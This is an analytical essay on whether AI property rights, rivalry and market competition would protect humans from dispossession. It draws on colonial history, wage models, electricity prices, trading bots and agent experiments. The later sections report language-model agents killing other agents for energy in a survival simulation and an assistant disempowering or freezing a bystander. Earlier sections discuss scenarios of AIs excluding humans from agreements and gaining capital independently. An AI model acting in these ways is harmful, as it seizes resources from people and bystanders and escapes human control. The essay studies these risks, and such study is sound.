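In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Soares and Yudkowsky argue that AIs could respect each other's property without respecting ours. If you saw a farmer take an egg from a hen, you wouldn't conclude that he might rob you next. Similarly, two AIs could agree on what each of them owns without agreeing that humans own most of the Earth. If they could inspect each other's minds, they wouldn't even need to judge each other by how they treated us. In the calculation above, Soares and Yudkowsky think q would be close to zero.

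Unlike the hens, which have never owned anything under the farmer's law, humans already own almost everything under the law through which AIs would acquire their first property. Soares and Yudkowsky address this difference by imagining a city whose laws give most of the property to mice, and whose human residents must obey decisions the mice make by running across a board. They can't say when or how this arrangement would end, but they predict the humans would end up with almost all the power.

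That seems right about mice, which couldn't tell that anyone was cheating them. But existing law does protect some owners who can't look after their own interests. A baby can inherit a house, and a court can punish a trustee who steals it. This isn't entirely reassuring, because the adults who run the courts were all once babies, and most people care about children. AIs will never have been human, so they would have to protect us out of compassion or out of fear that they might one day be in a similar position.

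Assadi replies to comparisons with animals by citing Grace, who thinks that ants could do useful jobs for us, such as cleaning pipes, and that we don't trade with them mainly because we can't communicate with them. Humans can understand an offer, so AIs could trade with us. Filan suggests in the AXRP interview that advanced AIs might use forms of cooperation that humans can't understand, just as ants can't understand trade. Assadi answers that humans could still take part in the simpler forms, as the ice cream seller does.

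Filan's other example is that humans don't stop killing pigs in the hope that AIs will later follow their example. Assadi argues that most people have never thought about this, whereas AIs will know from the start that more capable AIs will come after them. He adds that animals don't follow a rule against killing either. Filan replies that people who work on AI risk have thought about more capable successors, and he doesn't think most of them are vegetarian. This is only his impression, but it suggests that knowing you could later be the weaker one may not be enough to change how you treat those weaker than you.

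### What colonial powers did

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied to Hanson with an example from colonial history. He imagines a prophet in a Native American tribe who expects to benefit from whatever laws European nations use to keep the peace among themselves. The prophet would have been badly wrong. European nations fought each other constantly but still divided much of the rest of the world among themselves, more or less peacefully. Kokotajlo similarly expects AIs to cut humans out of their agreements, even if the AIs have different designs, owners and goals and compete fiercely.

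Assadi thinks people exaggerate how much conquerors took. Britain didn't confiscate all property in India, and some royal families kept their lands until 1948. He tells Filan that the Spanish let the Aztec royal family join their nobility because this made Mexico easier to govern. He also says the Mongols planned to kill the people of conquered China and turn the country into pasture, but an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to let the Chinese keep working and tax them instead.

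These examples show that conquerors often had reason to leave people some of their property. But these conquerors needed local rulers, workers or taxpayers, and none seems to have held back for fear of being conquered next. The examples therefore support Salib and Goldstein's argument better than Assadi's. An AI that could do everything without human help would have no such reason for restraint.

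Assadi discusses the Cherokee in more detail. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to switch from hunting to modern farming, which would need perhaps a tenth of the land. The United States would then take the rest through what Assadi calls a "semi-coerced sale". The Cherokee adopted modern farming and a government similar to the American one. But settlers invaded their land, and Andrew Jackson's administration broke the treaties and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi argues that breaking the treaties was irrational as well as unjust, because other tribes learned not to trust the United States, which made later wars more costly.

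The Cherokee case seems to count against Assadi more than for him. The Cherokee had signed treaties and adopted many American institutions, but they still lost their land. The precedent frightened other Native Americans, but they had little say in the decision. White landowners had no reason to think they would be next, so the fear stopped at a clear dividing line, as Grace warned it might.

Even Jefferson's policy, which Assadi considers economically rational but doesn't claim was just, would have taken most of the Cherokee land. If AIs treated humans the same way, humans with 400 units might keep only 40.

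Assadi considers Tasmania the closest thing to a rational case of total expropriation. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost much of its technology. Europeans arrived around 1800 and found no Tasmanian government to negotiate with. They killed many of the Tasmanians and sent the survivors to a penal colony, where they died out, although a small population of mixed descent survived elsewhere.

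Assadi concludes that expropriation is most likely when a much more powerful society suddenly encounters a separate, weaker one. Filan points out that AIs may eventually be at least that far ahead of humans. Assadi expects that by then AIs will have shared a property system with us for a long time. That shared history could make an important difference, but his colonial examples don't test this, because none involves a group that lost all its economic value after generations under the same law as everyone else.

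Assadi puts the risk of something like human extinction or slavery at 5–10% if AIs have property rights, and says it might be twice as high if they don't. These estimates are personal judgements, and they don't cover the possibility that humans survive but lose a large part of what they own. He also expects wars and revolutions in which some people lose their property.

### Weak states between rivals

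Small states between two larger rivals, known as buffer states, provide a more direct test of whether rivalry protects third parties. In *State Death in the International System*, Fazal (2004) found that buffer states were significantly more likely to disappear than other states, after accounting for power and alliances. Fazal argues that each rival fears the other will conquer the buffer state and become stronger, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone.

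Under the protection claim, an AI that fears a rival will take humans' resources would defend humans. Fazal's findings suggest that the same fear may instead lead it to try to take those resources first.

Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012) found in *When States Die* that involvement in a territorial dispute reliably predicted state death. Humans might similarly be at risk just because they hold something that an AI claims, even if no rival AI wants it. However, they define state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy. A state can die in this sense while its citizens keep their homes and savings, so these studies are better evidence about political independence than about private property.

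More encouragingly, Fazal also found that violent state death almost stopped after 1945 and that a state's power was only weakly related to its survival. *State Death* attributes the fate of states largely to political geography and changing norms about conquest. Most weak states survived even though the United States and the Soviet Union were rivals for much of the period after 1945. This may be the best historical evidence that rivals can follow a rule that also protects those who can't defend themselves.

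The comparison is still imperfect, because weak and strong states are the same kind of thing, unlike humans and AIs. A norm against conquering states protects the strong ones too, so they have a reason to support it even when the victim is weak. AIs would have a similar reason to protect humans if their rule covered all owners, but not if it covered only AIs. The norm against conquest also took a long time to develop, and half the countries on a world map from 1816 no longer exist.

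## How competition for land and energy reaches people through prices

A rule that protects every owner's property does not keep prices fixed. Even if AIs never steal, break a contract or lobby for a law that takes human property, they still need land for their machines and energy to run them, and many of them sell their work. Together, they can change what people pay and earn.

### A thousandfold rise in labour

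Take an economy whose output depends only on land and labour:

output = land^0.3 × labour^0.7

In this model, AIs can do any job exactly as well as a human. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, and a plot of land rents for what one more plot would add. With the model's formula, workers together receive 70% of output and landowners 30%.

At first, 100 people work 100 plots and produce 100 units. Then 99,900 AI workers join them, so labour rises a thousandfold while land stays the same.

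| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 12,589 |
| Wage | 0.70 | 0.088 |
| Rent per plot | 0.30 | 37.8 |
| Income of a worker with no land | 0.70 | 0.088 |
| Income of a worker who owns one plot | 1.00 | 37.9 |
| Income of a worker who owns ten plots | 3.70 | 378 |

The wage falls to about one eighth of its old level, because 1,000^−0.3 is about 0.126. Rent rises about 126 times, because 1,000^0.7 is about 126. If each person owns one plot, everyone becomes almost 38 times richer. If ten people own all the land, they become about a hundred times richer and the other ninety lose seven-eighths of their income. Total human income rises to about 3,785 units in both cases, so it could rise even while most people lose most of their income.

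The landless lose more than the table shows, because they need somewhere to live. Suppose each rents one-hundredth of a plot. The rent used to be 0.003 units, less than half a percent of the wage, and is now 0.378, more than four times the wage. A day's wage buys one eighth as many goods as before, but only a thousandth as much land.

### Net buyers and net sellers

Rising rents make net sellers of land, who own more than they use and rent out the rest, richer, and net buyers, who use more than they own, poorer. Someone who owns exactly the land they use neither gains nor loses, and could move somewhere cheaper and rent the old place to an AI. Likewise, a household with enough solar panels to sell power gains when electricity becomes more expensive, and one that buys all its power loses.

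Workers also sell labour, and AIs drive down its price. In the example, a worker therefore has to be a net seller of about one-sixtieth of a plot before the extra rent makes up for the lost wage.

Owning a home may not be enough to protect people from rising land prices. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel point out that the price of the median US house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of a house's value comes from the building or from being near other people, and Trammell and Patel expect both to matter less in an automated economy.

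Landowners do best when many AIs bid against one another. If the AIs bid as cautiously as the agents in Fish and colleagues' auctions, where the seller received about 77% of the item's value, a plot in the example would rent for 29 units instead of 38. For people with no land, this competition only raises the rent they pay. The claim that competition protects humans is therefore more plausible for those who own what the AIs are bidding for.

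### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett makes a more general version of the argument in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean technology that can replace human workers in every task, including physical tasks and any new ones people invent.

At first, ordinary physical capital might be the scarce factor. The world's supply of computing power doubles every few years, but doubling the US railway network would be a huge undertaking. If AI workers multiply much faster than the railways, factories and roads they need, each additional worker adds less to output. Investment can eventually expand the railways, and AIs would speed this up, but it can't create more land. Barnett compares this to the world before the Industrial Revolution, when growing populations shared a limited amount of farmland and wages kept falling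 back to subsistence.

In that older economy, wages had a floor, because when they fell too low, people starved, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. If AIs can do every job, the floor is the cost of running an AI, which could be well below the cost of feeding a person.

Barnett guesses that human wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. The production formula shows how wages could fall that far, but not how likely that is.

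The gains from trade through comparative advantage that Salib and Goldstein describe don't rule this out, because they don't guarantee any minimum for what humans earn. If many copies of their lawyer entered the market and the value of her time fell from $1,000 an hour to $10, she would pay the accountant at most $5 for the half-hour job.

### Can technology keep wages up?

Since the Industrial Revolution, innovation has outpaced population growth, and wages have risen. Barnett thinks AI could keep this going for many years by speeding up research. In the land and labour example, technology would have to make the economy about eight times as productive to keep wages level after a thousandfold rise in labour. If the number of AI workers doubled every year, productivity would have to rise by about 23% a year.

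Barnett's reason for long-run pessimism is that innovation must eventually run into physical limits. Even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good argument that growth must end some day, but it is little help in predicting the next century, when 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by only 2.7.

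Better technology may also do little for a worker who needs land. An eightfold rise in productivity would bring the wage in the example back to 0.70, but it would also raise the rent eightfold again, to about 300 units a plot. The worker's home would still cost more than four times the wage. Technology would have to reduce how much land a person needs to help this worker, for instance through taller buildings or food that grows in less space.

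The size of the wage fall depends heavily on land's share of income. Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive about 5% of world income, compared with 30% in the example. With exponents of 0.05 for land and 0.95 for labour, a thousandfold rise in labour would cut the wage by only about 29%, and a 41% rise in productivity would restore it. They expect the resource share to stay low, perhaps for a long time, and to approach 100% only if AIs fill the world with solar panels and robot factories. The example therefore describes a late stage of growth better than the next few years, unless some other scarce factor replaces land.

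### Rising wages before a collapse

AIs may be able to do some jobs long before they can do all of them. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide human work into many small tasks and assume that machines take over the simplest ones first. The tasks complement one another, so output falls if any of them has too few workers or machines.

Automating more tasks has two effects on wages. Cheap machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable, because those tasks limit total output. But the same workers also crowd into fewer tasks, which pushes wages down. Wages rise while the first effect is stronger and fall once the second is. Eventually there are too many workers for the tasks that only humans can do, so some have to compete with machines directly, and everyone's wage then equals the cost of having a machine do the same work.

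One of their illustrations assumes that machines could do ten times as much work as humans and that the tasks are strong complements. Their formula gives the following wages, with the starting wage set to 1:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 |
| 80% | 6.6 |
| 82% | 6.8 |
| 85% | 6.0 |
| 90% | 1.6 |
| 91% or more | 1.0 |

Wages rise almost sevenfold and then lose all of that gain while machines take over another 9% of tasks. Wages would be a poor warning of the fall, since they are highest just before it. When humans start competing directly with machines depends on the amount of capital per worker. With equal amounts of machine and human work, this happens when machines can do half the tasks.

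A wage collapse could also be temporary. In Korinek and Suh's "bout of automation" simulation, AI takes over many tasks within a few years but cannot do others. Wages collapse, then start to recover after about nine years, once investment has supplied enough machines to make human labour scarce again.

Scarce land or minerals make the outlook for wages worse. In the most conventional scenario of one simulation study, machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, and wages rise forever if there is no fixed resource. With a fixed resource that receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years, and workers lose their scarcity value after 25. This version leaves out general improvements in technology, which is a serious omission for a simulation covering decades. When machines can help with research, the returns to all factors of production rise, including wages.

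### Work people want humans to do

People may keep some jobs because customers or voters prefer it. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. If there are enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even after machines can do everything. Barnett thinks people will hesitate for a while to trust AIs with management and government, and that regulation could protect some workers from competition.

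In the example where ten people own all the land, they receive about 3,777 units of rent. Spending about 2.6% of it on things that only the other ninety people could provide would restore those people's old standard of living, even with the higher cost of housing. This seems quite achievable, since rich people already pay for live performances and personal service. But the landowners would have to want human work, and an AI landowner that wanted only more computing power would not buy such services.

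Barnett separates wages from welfare for a similar reason. He is broadly optimistic about human welfare even if wages collapse, because people could live on investments, government support or charity. In the example, a tax of about 2.6% on the ten owners' rent could have the same effect as their spending. He adds that people might later lose their wealth to expropriation or revolution, when they could no longer earn a living from work. Their welfare would then depend on who owns the land and the machines.

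### Who would own the capital?

Trammell and Patel assume that people will own the AIs. In the example, the owners of the AI workers would receive about 8,800 units, more than twice the total rent. Humans as a group would therefore receive the whole output, though individual humans might receive almost none of it.

In the past, accumulating capital tended to limit inequality. Each hammer was useful only with a worker to swing it, so extra hammers lowered the return on hammers and raised the value of labor. Once robots can use the hammers, wealthy people can keep accumulating machines without hiring more people, and workers no longer share in the gains through higher wages.

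Ownership is already much more unequal than income. On the Gini scale, 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything. The US figure is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth, and at least about 0.9 for shares in public companies. The wealthiest 1% of Americans own 54% of those shares, and the poorest half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Trammell and Patel think the Gini for income could reach levels like 0.95 after full automation. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63.

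Trammell and Patel expect the gap to keep growing, because rich people tend to save more and have access to better investments. A family that sold its capital and spent the money could probably never recover, because it would have no valuable labour to sell. Poorer countries could no longer catch up by putting their workers to better use. All of this assumes full automation, and Trammell and Patel make no claim about when that will happen.

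Governments could tax capital and share the proceeds. Trammell and Patel think this would be easier in a society that no longer relies on people's effort, because it has less need to reward that effort. But investors could move their robot factories to any country with lower taxes, which would make capital harder to tax. Land can't move, but a tax on natural resources could raise at most about 5% of world income unless their share of income grows.

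### Would humans end up like the aristocrats?

Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that humans might not remain the owners of capital for long, even in a peaceful world. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats controlled politics and owned most of the land, then the main form of capital. They seemed ideally placed to profit from industry, which needed huge investments, but within a century or two they had lost their dominance, in some countries without violence.

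Millidge thinks humans living off the work of AIs would be in the same position. AIs would create new kinds of capital, and most of the growth would come from new businesses that existing investors couldn't easily identify or buy into. The AIs running these businesses would know far more about them than their human shareholders. Even if humans owned all the capital at first, they couldn't set prices precisely enough to capture every gain, so independent AIs would begin to accumulate capital of their own.

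Small losses can greatly reduce humans' share of the world's capital if they recur. If that share shrinks by 1% in each round of investment, it falls to half its starting level after 69 rounds and to a tenth after about 230. Millidge thinks incumbents today probably capture less than half the value of new growth. If humans' share halved in each round, about 3% of the original share would remain after five rounds.

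Humans can get richer even as their share falls. With a 1% leak, this happens as long as the total grows by slightly more than 1% each round, but with a 50% leak, the total would have to more than double. Millidge thinks people would probably live much better than they do now while their relative power declined. He also expects humans to keep political power for longer than economic power, and to receive some of the surplus through the welfare state. These points address fears of poverty, but not his concern about control. They are also less reassuring for tenants, who have to outbid AIs for the same land.

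Another reply is that the industrialists who overtook the aristocrats could own factories and keep the profits, while AIs can do that only if people let them. Millidge sees little economic reason to build fully independent AIs, and he would prevent AIs from supporting themselves and operating without human direction. Assadi's proposal to give AIs property rights would give them a way to support themselves, which is what Millidge worries about.

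The disagreement with Trammell and Patel is therefore partly about whether AIs are property or owners. They also expect everyone with the same budget to get equally good investment advice from AI, which would help people find new businesses to invest in. But Millidge could answer that good advice is of limited use if the fastest-growing firms don't need outside money.

Barnett's argument that landowners would do extremely well also seems to conflict with their history, but the two may describe different periods. Aristocrats fell behind because factories produced far more per acre than farms, which made land less important. Barnett is describing a later period, when technology has stopped improving and land is scarce again. To benefit, a family would have to keep its land throughout the first period, when selling it to invest in something else might look much wiser.

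### Data centres and electricity bills

Companies buying electricity for their data centres have already caused a measured rise in the price of power, which households also need. These new buyers include firms that compete to build AI, but they are not AI agents themselves.

The best evidence comes from PJM Interconnection, which runs the electricity grid for 67 million people in 13 US states and Washington, D.C. Besides buying energy, PJM pays power plants to be available in a future year. It sets the price of this capacity at auction, and every winning plant receives the same price. Extra demand from data centres therefore raises the cost of all the capacity sold, including what households would have needed anyway.

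PJM's capacity auction for 2028/2029 produced $16.4 billion in charges. The *Market Monitor Report* (2026) from Monitoring Analytics, the grid's independent monitor, attributes $6.3 billion of this (38%) to data centres, along with $29.4 billion (46%) of the charges from the last four auctions. Some of that demand doesn't exist yet. PJM buys capacity to meet its forecasts, so customers can pay for competition from data centres that haven't been built.

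The $6.3 billion would be about $94 a person for the year if it were spread evenly over the region's population. Households will pay only part of that, since businesses and data centres also buy capacity. Power Magazine notes that the $16.4 billion isn't the total cost to customers, because some utilities supply their own power or have separate contracts that the auction price doesn't affect.

Unlike land, electricity supply can grow, but in the short run it can be almost as fixed. High prices should attract new power plants, which would eventually bring prices down, but so far the response has been small. The same auction secured only about 525 megawatts of new or upgraded capacity, while PJM's forecast of peak demand rose by about 2,000 megawatts. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) cites PJM's conclusion that the market in its present form can't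 secure enough supply because it commits to a price for only one year.

Capacity is only part of the cost of power. Utility Dive (2026) reports that wholesale power in the region cost $67 billion in 2025, up 54% from 2024, with the cost of energy itself up 51%. In the first half of 2026, the total wholesale price rose to $114.50 per megawatt-hour, from $76.16 a year earlier. Monitoring Analytics calculates that it would have been $103.40 without data centres' effect on capacity prices. That effect added about 11% to the price, but most of the increase came from higher energy costs.

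The monitor's breakdown doesn't support the claim in Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers trigger massive 'irreversible' 76% electricity price spike* (2026) that data centres caused the entire rise in the first quarter. However, the monitor's own estimate may be too low, because it leaves out any effect data centres had on the price of energy or transmission (Utility Dive, 2026).

The effect on household bills is harder to establish, and it may differ between regions. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a report by the consultancy E3, notes that some of the largest rate increases came where demand for electricity had fallen. It says that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found similar results everywhere except in the PJM region, and that researchers at Georgia Tech found that rates rose slightly on average after the first data centres arrived in a sample of US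 counties. Where a grid has spare capacity, a large new customer can lower other people's bills by sharing the grid's fixed costs.

Nobody in the PJM region has lost property to a data centre, but higher prices move money from households, which are net buyers of power, to the owners of power plants, who are net sellers. Unlike the tenants in the land example, these households have regulators and consumer advocates who can try to change the market's rules. Large technology companies promised at the White House in March 2026 to cover their own costs, but the promise isn't binding. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's market monitor, wants data centres to buy capacity in a separate auction. In November, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reported that the monitor and state consumer advocates had asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it removed data centres from the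 demand forecast. A separate auction could stop data centres from raising what households pay for capacity, but they could still raise energy prices, because both would buy energy in the same market.

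## What automated competition has done to bystanders so far

People at the companies that drive up electricity prices still decide what to buy. Software has made such decisions for years in stock trading and on blockchains, in contests too fast for people to join. Researchers have measured some of what this costs everyone else. Experiments with language-model agents cover situations that these markets don't, such as a resource that can run out, but most don't include bystanders.

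### Racing to trade on an old price

On a stock exchange, some firms make a business of offering both to buy and to sell the same share, at slightly different prices. Investors can then trade whenever they like, and the firm earns the gap between the two prices, known as the spread. A race starts when one of these offers goes out of date:

1. A firm offers to sell a share at £10.00.
2. News arrives, or the price of a related investment moves, and the share is now worth £10.02.
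3. The firm's computers send a message to cancel the offer. At the same moment, other firms' computers send orders to buy at £10.00.
4. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If the cancellation is first, no one trades. If a buy order is first, the firm that sent it gains 2p a share and the firm that made the offer loses 2p.

All the firms see the same news, so the fastest one wins. If five equally fast firms take part, including the one that made the offer, that firm loses four times in five, and with ten firms it loses nine times in ten. To recover its losses, it sets a wider spread, which a pension fund pays even though it never takes part in a race.

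Competition usually erodes easy profits. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) argues that the profit from being fastest survives because of a flaw in the market's design. Budish (2016) notes in a later set of slides that however fast firms become, one message still arrives first, even if only by a nanosecond. Faster computers therefore change who gets the profit but don't remove it. Firms keep paying for more speed, for instance by putting their machines next to the exchange's, and the 2013 paper calls the result never-ending and socially wasteful.

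Ordinary trading records don't show these races because they leave out failed orders. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) instead studied the messages that firms send to the exchange, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel. They found about one race a minute in each stock in the FTSE 100, an index of large companies listed in London. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and they accounted for about 20% of all trading.

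The average race was worth only about half of the smallest possible price move. But there were so many races that Aquilina and colleagues estimate they act like a 0.005% tax on trading, or about 50p on a £10,000 share purchase. They estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. These firms don't keep everything that investors lose, because they spend some of it on the equipment they need to compete.

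Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, reports that defenders of high-speed trading say it benefits investors by making markets more efficient and easier to trade in. Both sides could be right. Suppose automation has cut the cost of a trade from 10 units to 6. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that trading would cost 17% less without these races, which would save about 1 of the remaining 6 units. Investors would then be 4 units better off than before automation, but still paying about 1 more than they need to. Aquilina and colleagues set out to measure only the harmful side of high-speed trading, so their study doesn't show whether investors have gained overall.

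Budish and colleagues propose that the exchange collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then fill them all at once in an auction. The firm with the outdated offer would usually have time to cancel it. If it didn't cancel in time, the firms that wanted its shares would have to outbid one another, pushing the price up towards £10.02. The same rivals would have the same motives, but they would compete on price, and most of the prize would go to the firm that now loses it.

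### Bots that fill up a blockchain

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain together. Each new block has room for a limited amount of computation, measured in units called gas, and users pay for the gas they use. Base and OP Mainnet are networks built on top of Ethereum, a larger blockchain, to handle more transactions at lower cost.

The prize here resembles the one in stock trading. When a digital token has different prices on two exchanges, the first bot to buy it on one and sell it on the other keeps the difference. These networks keep pending transactions private to stop bots from jumping ahead of users, so a bot can't see an opportunity coming. Instead, it sends a small program into the block in case there is a profit to be made. The program checks prices on dozens of exchanges and trades only if it finds a profit.

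Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* describes a bot on Base that made about 350 failed attempts for every success. (MEV is the industry's term for profits that depend on where a transaction falls in a block.) One of its successful trades earned 12 cents. A simple trade of this kind needs about 200,000 gas, but the bot used about 132 million per success, counting failures.

On OP Mainnet, bots that searched without trading used about 57% of the gas and paid about 9% of the fees, so everyone else paid roughly thirteen times as much per unit of gas as the bots did. In November 2024, Base was processing 15 million gas a second, and these failed searches left 12 million for other users. Over the next four months Base added another 11 million, and the bots used almost all of it. Other users still had their 12 million, but their share had fallen from 80% to about 46%. This is another case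 of a growing total in which third parties keep what they have but gain almost nothing.

The bots' constant demand also raises fees. Flashbots calls the effect significant but doesn't estimate its size. Since a typical fee is around one cent, many users may not notice the increase. The higher fees may do more harm by keeping services from starting if they need millions of nearly free transactions, as a social network that runs on a blockchain would.

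Flashbots is developing a remedy, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. Other measurements confirm the problem but differ on its size. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* finds that this type of trading used 51% of the gas on Base and 55% on Optimism in the first quarter of 2025, but only about 7% on Arbitrum. Category Labs' *Blockspace Under Pressure* puts the share at around a quarter on both Base and Arbitrum for all of 2025.

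The bots don't always absorb new capacity. The capacity left for other users on Base began to grow again at the end of February 2025, around the time a boom in speculative tokens faded. With less trading, there were fewer price differences to exploit, so searching blindly for them was less profitable.

Flashbots' proposed remedy is much like the stock-market auction. Bots would see pending transactions, with strict limits on how they could use them, and would bid money for a place in the block. A bot could then search elsewhere and use the network only to trade. At present, a bot improves its chances by using more gas. Two operators accounted for over 80% of the failed searching on Base.

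### Agents and a resource that can run out

A blockchain gets new space with every block, however much the bots wasted in the last one, but other shared resources don't recover from overuse. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share such a resource. Each agent gains by taking more now, but if they all take too much, less is left for everyone later. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes groups of five agents, each running its own copy of the same model.

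In the original GovSim experiments, only the most powerful models kept the resource going, and the best of them did so in fewer than 54% of cases. Groups did better when the agents could talk to each other. Those models are now more than two years old, so their success rate is weak evidence about current models. GovSim doesn't include bystanders who depend on the resource without harvesting it, but a collapse would hurt them as much as it hurts the agents.

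Agents can also take from one another. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents on a grid where they use up energy with every step and die when it runs out. The instructions didn't tell them to survive, but did tell them they could share energy or kill another agent for its energy. In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no other source. Staying still used 1 unit a step, so each had about 20 steps to live.

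GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83% of trials. The paper links aggression to larger models, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. All the rates are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests as few as six trials per model. Adding one sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%.

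In a version of the simulation where energy was plentiful and the population had reached its limit, GPT-4.1-mini agents stayed where they were, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring although they didn't need more energy. Neither model was told how much energy to seek, so one model's stopping when it has enough is no guide to whether another will.

The victims in these trials were other agents with the same strength and options, so the attack rates are poor evidence about how agents would treat people. Agents might treat people better because of their training, or worse because people can't strike back.

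### Do smarter agents crowd each other more?

In another group of experiments, agents can't take from one another, but they can all request the same resource at once. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) gives the example of hospital monitors, pumps and ventilators that share one wireless channel. If too many transmit at the same time, an urgent alert may arrive late for the patient, who is a bystander to the competition.

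Johnson simulated seven agents. In each round, every agent either requests access or holds back, without knowing how many the system can serve. He used very small language models, such as GPT-2, because he was thinking of cheap devices that can't run anything larger. He compared agents that toss a weighted coin with more sophisticated ones that run different models, learn from their results and, in some versions, form groups. The coin-tossers overloaded the system least often when it could serve fewer than about half of the agents, but when it could serve more than that, the most sophisticated agents almost never overloaded it.

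The comparison gives the coin-tossing agents an advantage, because their coin's odds are already set to match the system's capacity. If there is room for two agents out of seven, each asks with a probability of two-sevenths, which causes an overload about 32% of the time. The result therefore partly shows that a designer's good rule can beat learning by trial and error when resources are scarce.

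Johnson also reports that some agents profit while the system fails, but their win rate mostly reflects how often they avoided the crowd and is not evidence that they got more of the resource. When the system had room for only one agent, it was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, and the most successful group of agents won 84.2% of the time. An agent in this game also wins by holding back during an overload. Even if these agents won every round without an overload, they must have won at least three-quarters of all rounds by staying out.

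Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, ran a similar game with larger commercial models and told the agents the capacity. With four agents and room for two, the larger models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models did so in 53.8%, and agents deciding by coin toss would do so in about 31%. Mori and Johnson warn that the groups also differed in other ways, including the personalities in their instructions. With three agents and room for one, agents told to be optimistic overloaded the system in 89% of rounds, compared with 25% for agents told to be cautious.

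The agents closest to bystanders in these games are those that seldom ask for the resource, and the others didn't leave a share for them. Across all the experiments, the quarter of agents that asked least often went an average of 73.5 consecutive rounds without getting the resource, and three of them got nothing in 100 rounds. The agents that asked most often, in about 85% of rounds, also rarely succeeded, because they kept causing overloads. The most successful group asked in about 59% of rounds.

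*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports that current models still crowd each other. In the last stage of the test, nine agents each have one job to finish before a deadline, and all choose between two servers at the same time. One server can take six jobs and the other two. The larger one has just recovered from a failure, and the agents see a record of a job it completed.

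Four of the five models sent all or nearly all of their jobs to the larger server. The larger server finished six jobs while the smaller one stood idle, so three users missed the deadline when only one had to. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured the smaller server and finished fewer than five jobs on average. Reminding Claude Haiku 5.5 that nine agents were competing made no difference.

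Ezaki and colleagues then gave the agents random numbers without saying what the numbers were for. The table shows the average number of jobs completed, out of eight.

| Model | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different number for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
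| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

Copies of a model that receive the same information tend to make the same choice. For two of the models, any difference between the agents was enough to make them choose differently. In an earlier test, for instance, Sol never chose the smaller server when its number was below 0.7, and usually chose it when the number was higher.

The study counts the idle server as a loss, but an outsider with a job to run could have used the two free places. If the agents had divided themselves perfectly, they would have filled all eight. Poor coordination among agents may therefore leave spare resources for humans, and better coordination could remove them. This helps only outsiders who can use what the agents overlook, which excludes a hospital patient whose alert has to go through the crowded channel.

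In both studies, the damage from crowding depended on scarcity as well as on how the agents behaved. When only six jobs were left, or when the agents had an extra round before the deadline, crowding did no harm and they finished every job they could have. Johnson's coin-tossing agents lost their advantage once the system could serve more than half of all agents.

### Helping one person at another's expense

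*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* places a simulated user, a bystander and an AI assistant on a five-by-five grid with boxes that can block the way. The user and the bystander each try to reach their own goal, and a new goal appears whenever they succeed. The assistant learns to help the user and gets no reward for anything that happens to the bystander.

The researchers measured how much the bystander's actions influenced what happened over the next three steps. They counted the bystander as disempowered if this influence was lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random. They tested 100 random layouts at each of four levels of ability, with two versions of the assistant. One infers the user's goal and helps with it, while the other tries to give the user as much influence over the future as possible. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost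 influence.

| What the assistant can do | Helps with the user's goal | Increases the user's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 49% | 43% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 61% | 56% |
| Move any box | 58% | 31% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 96% | 27% |

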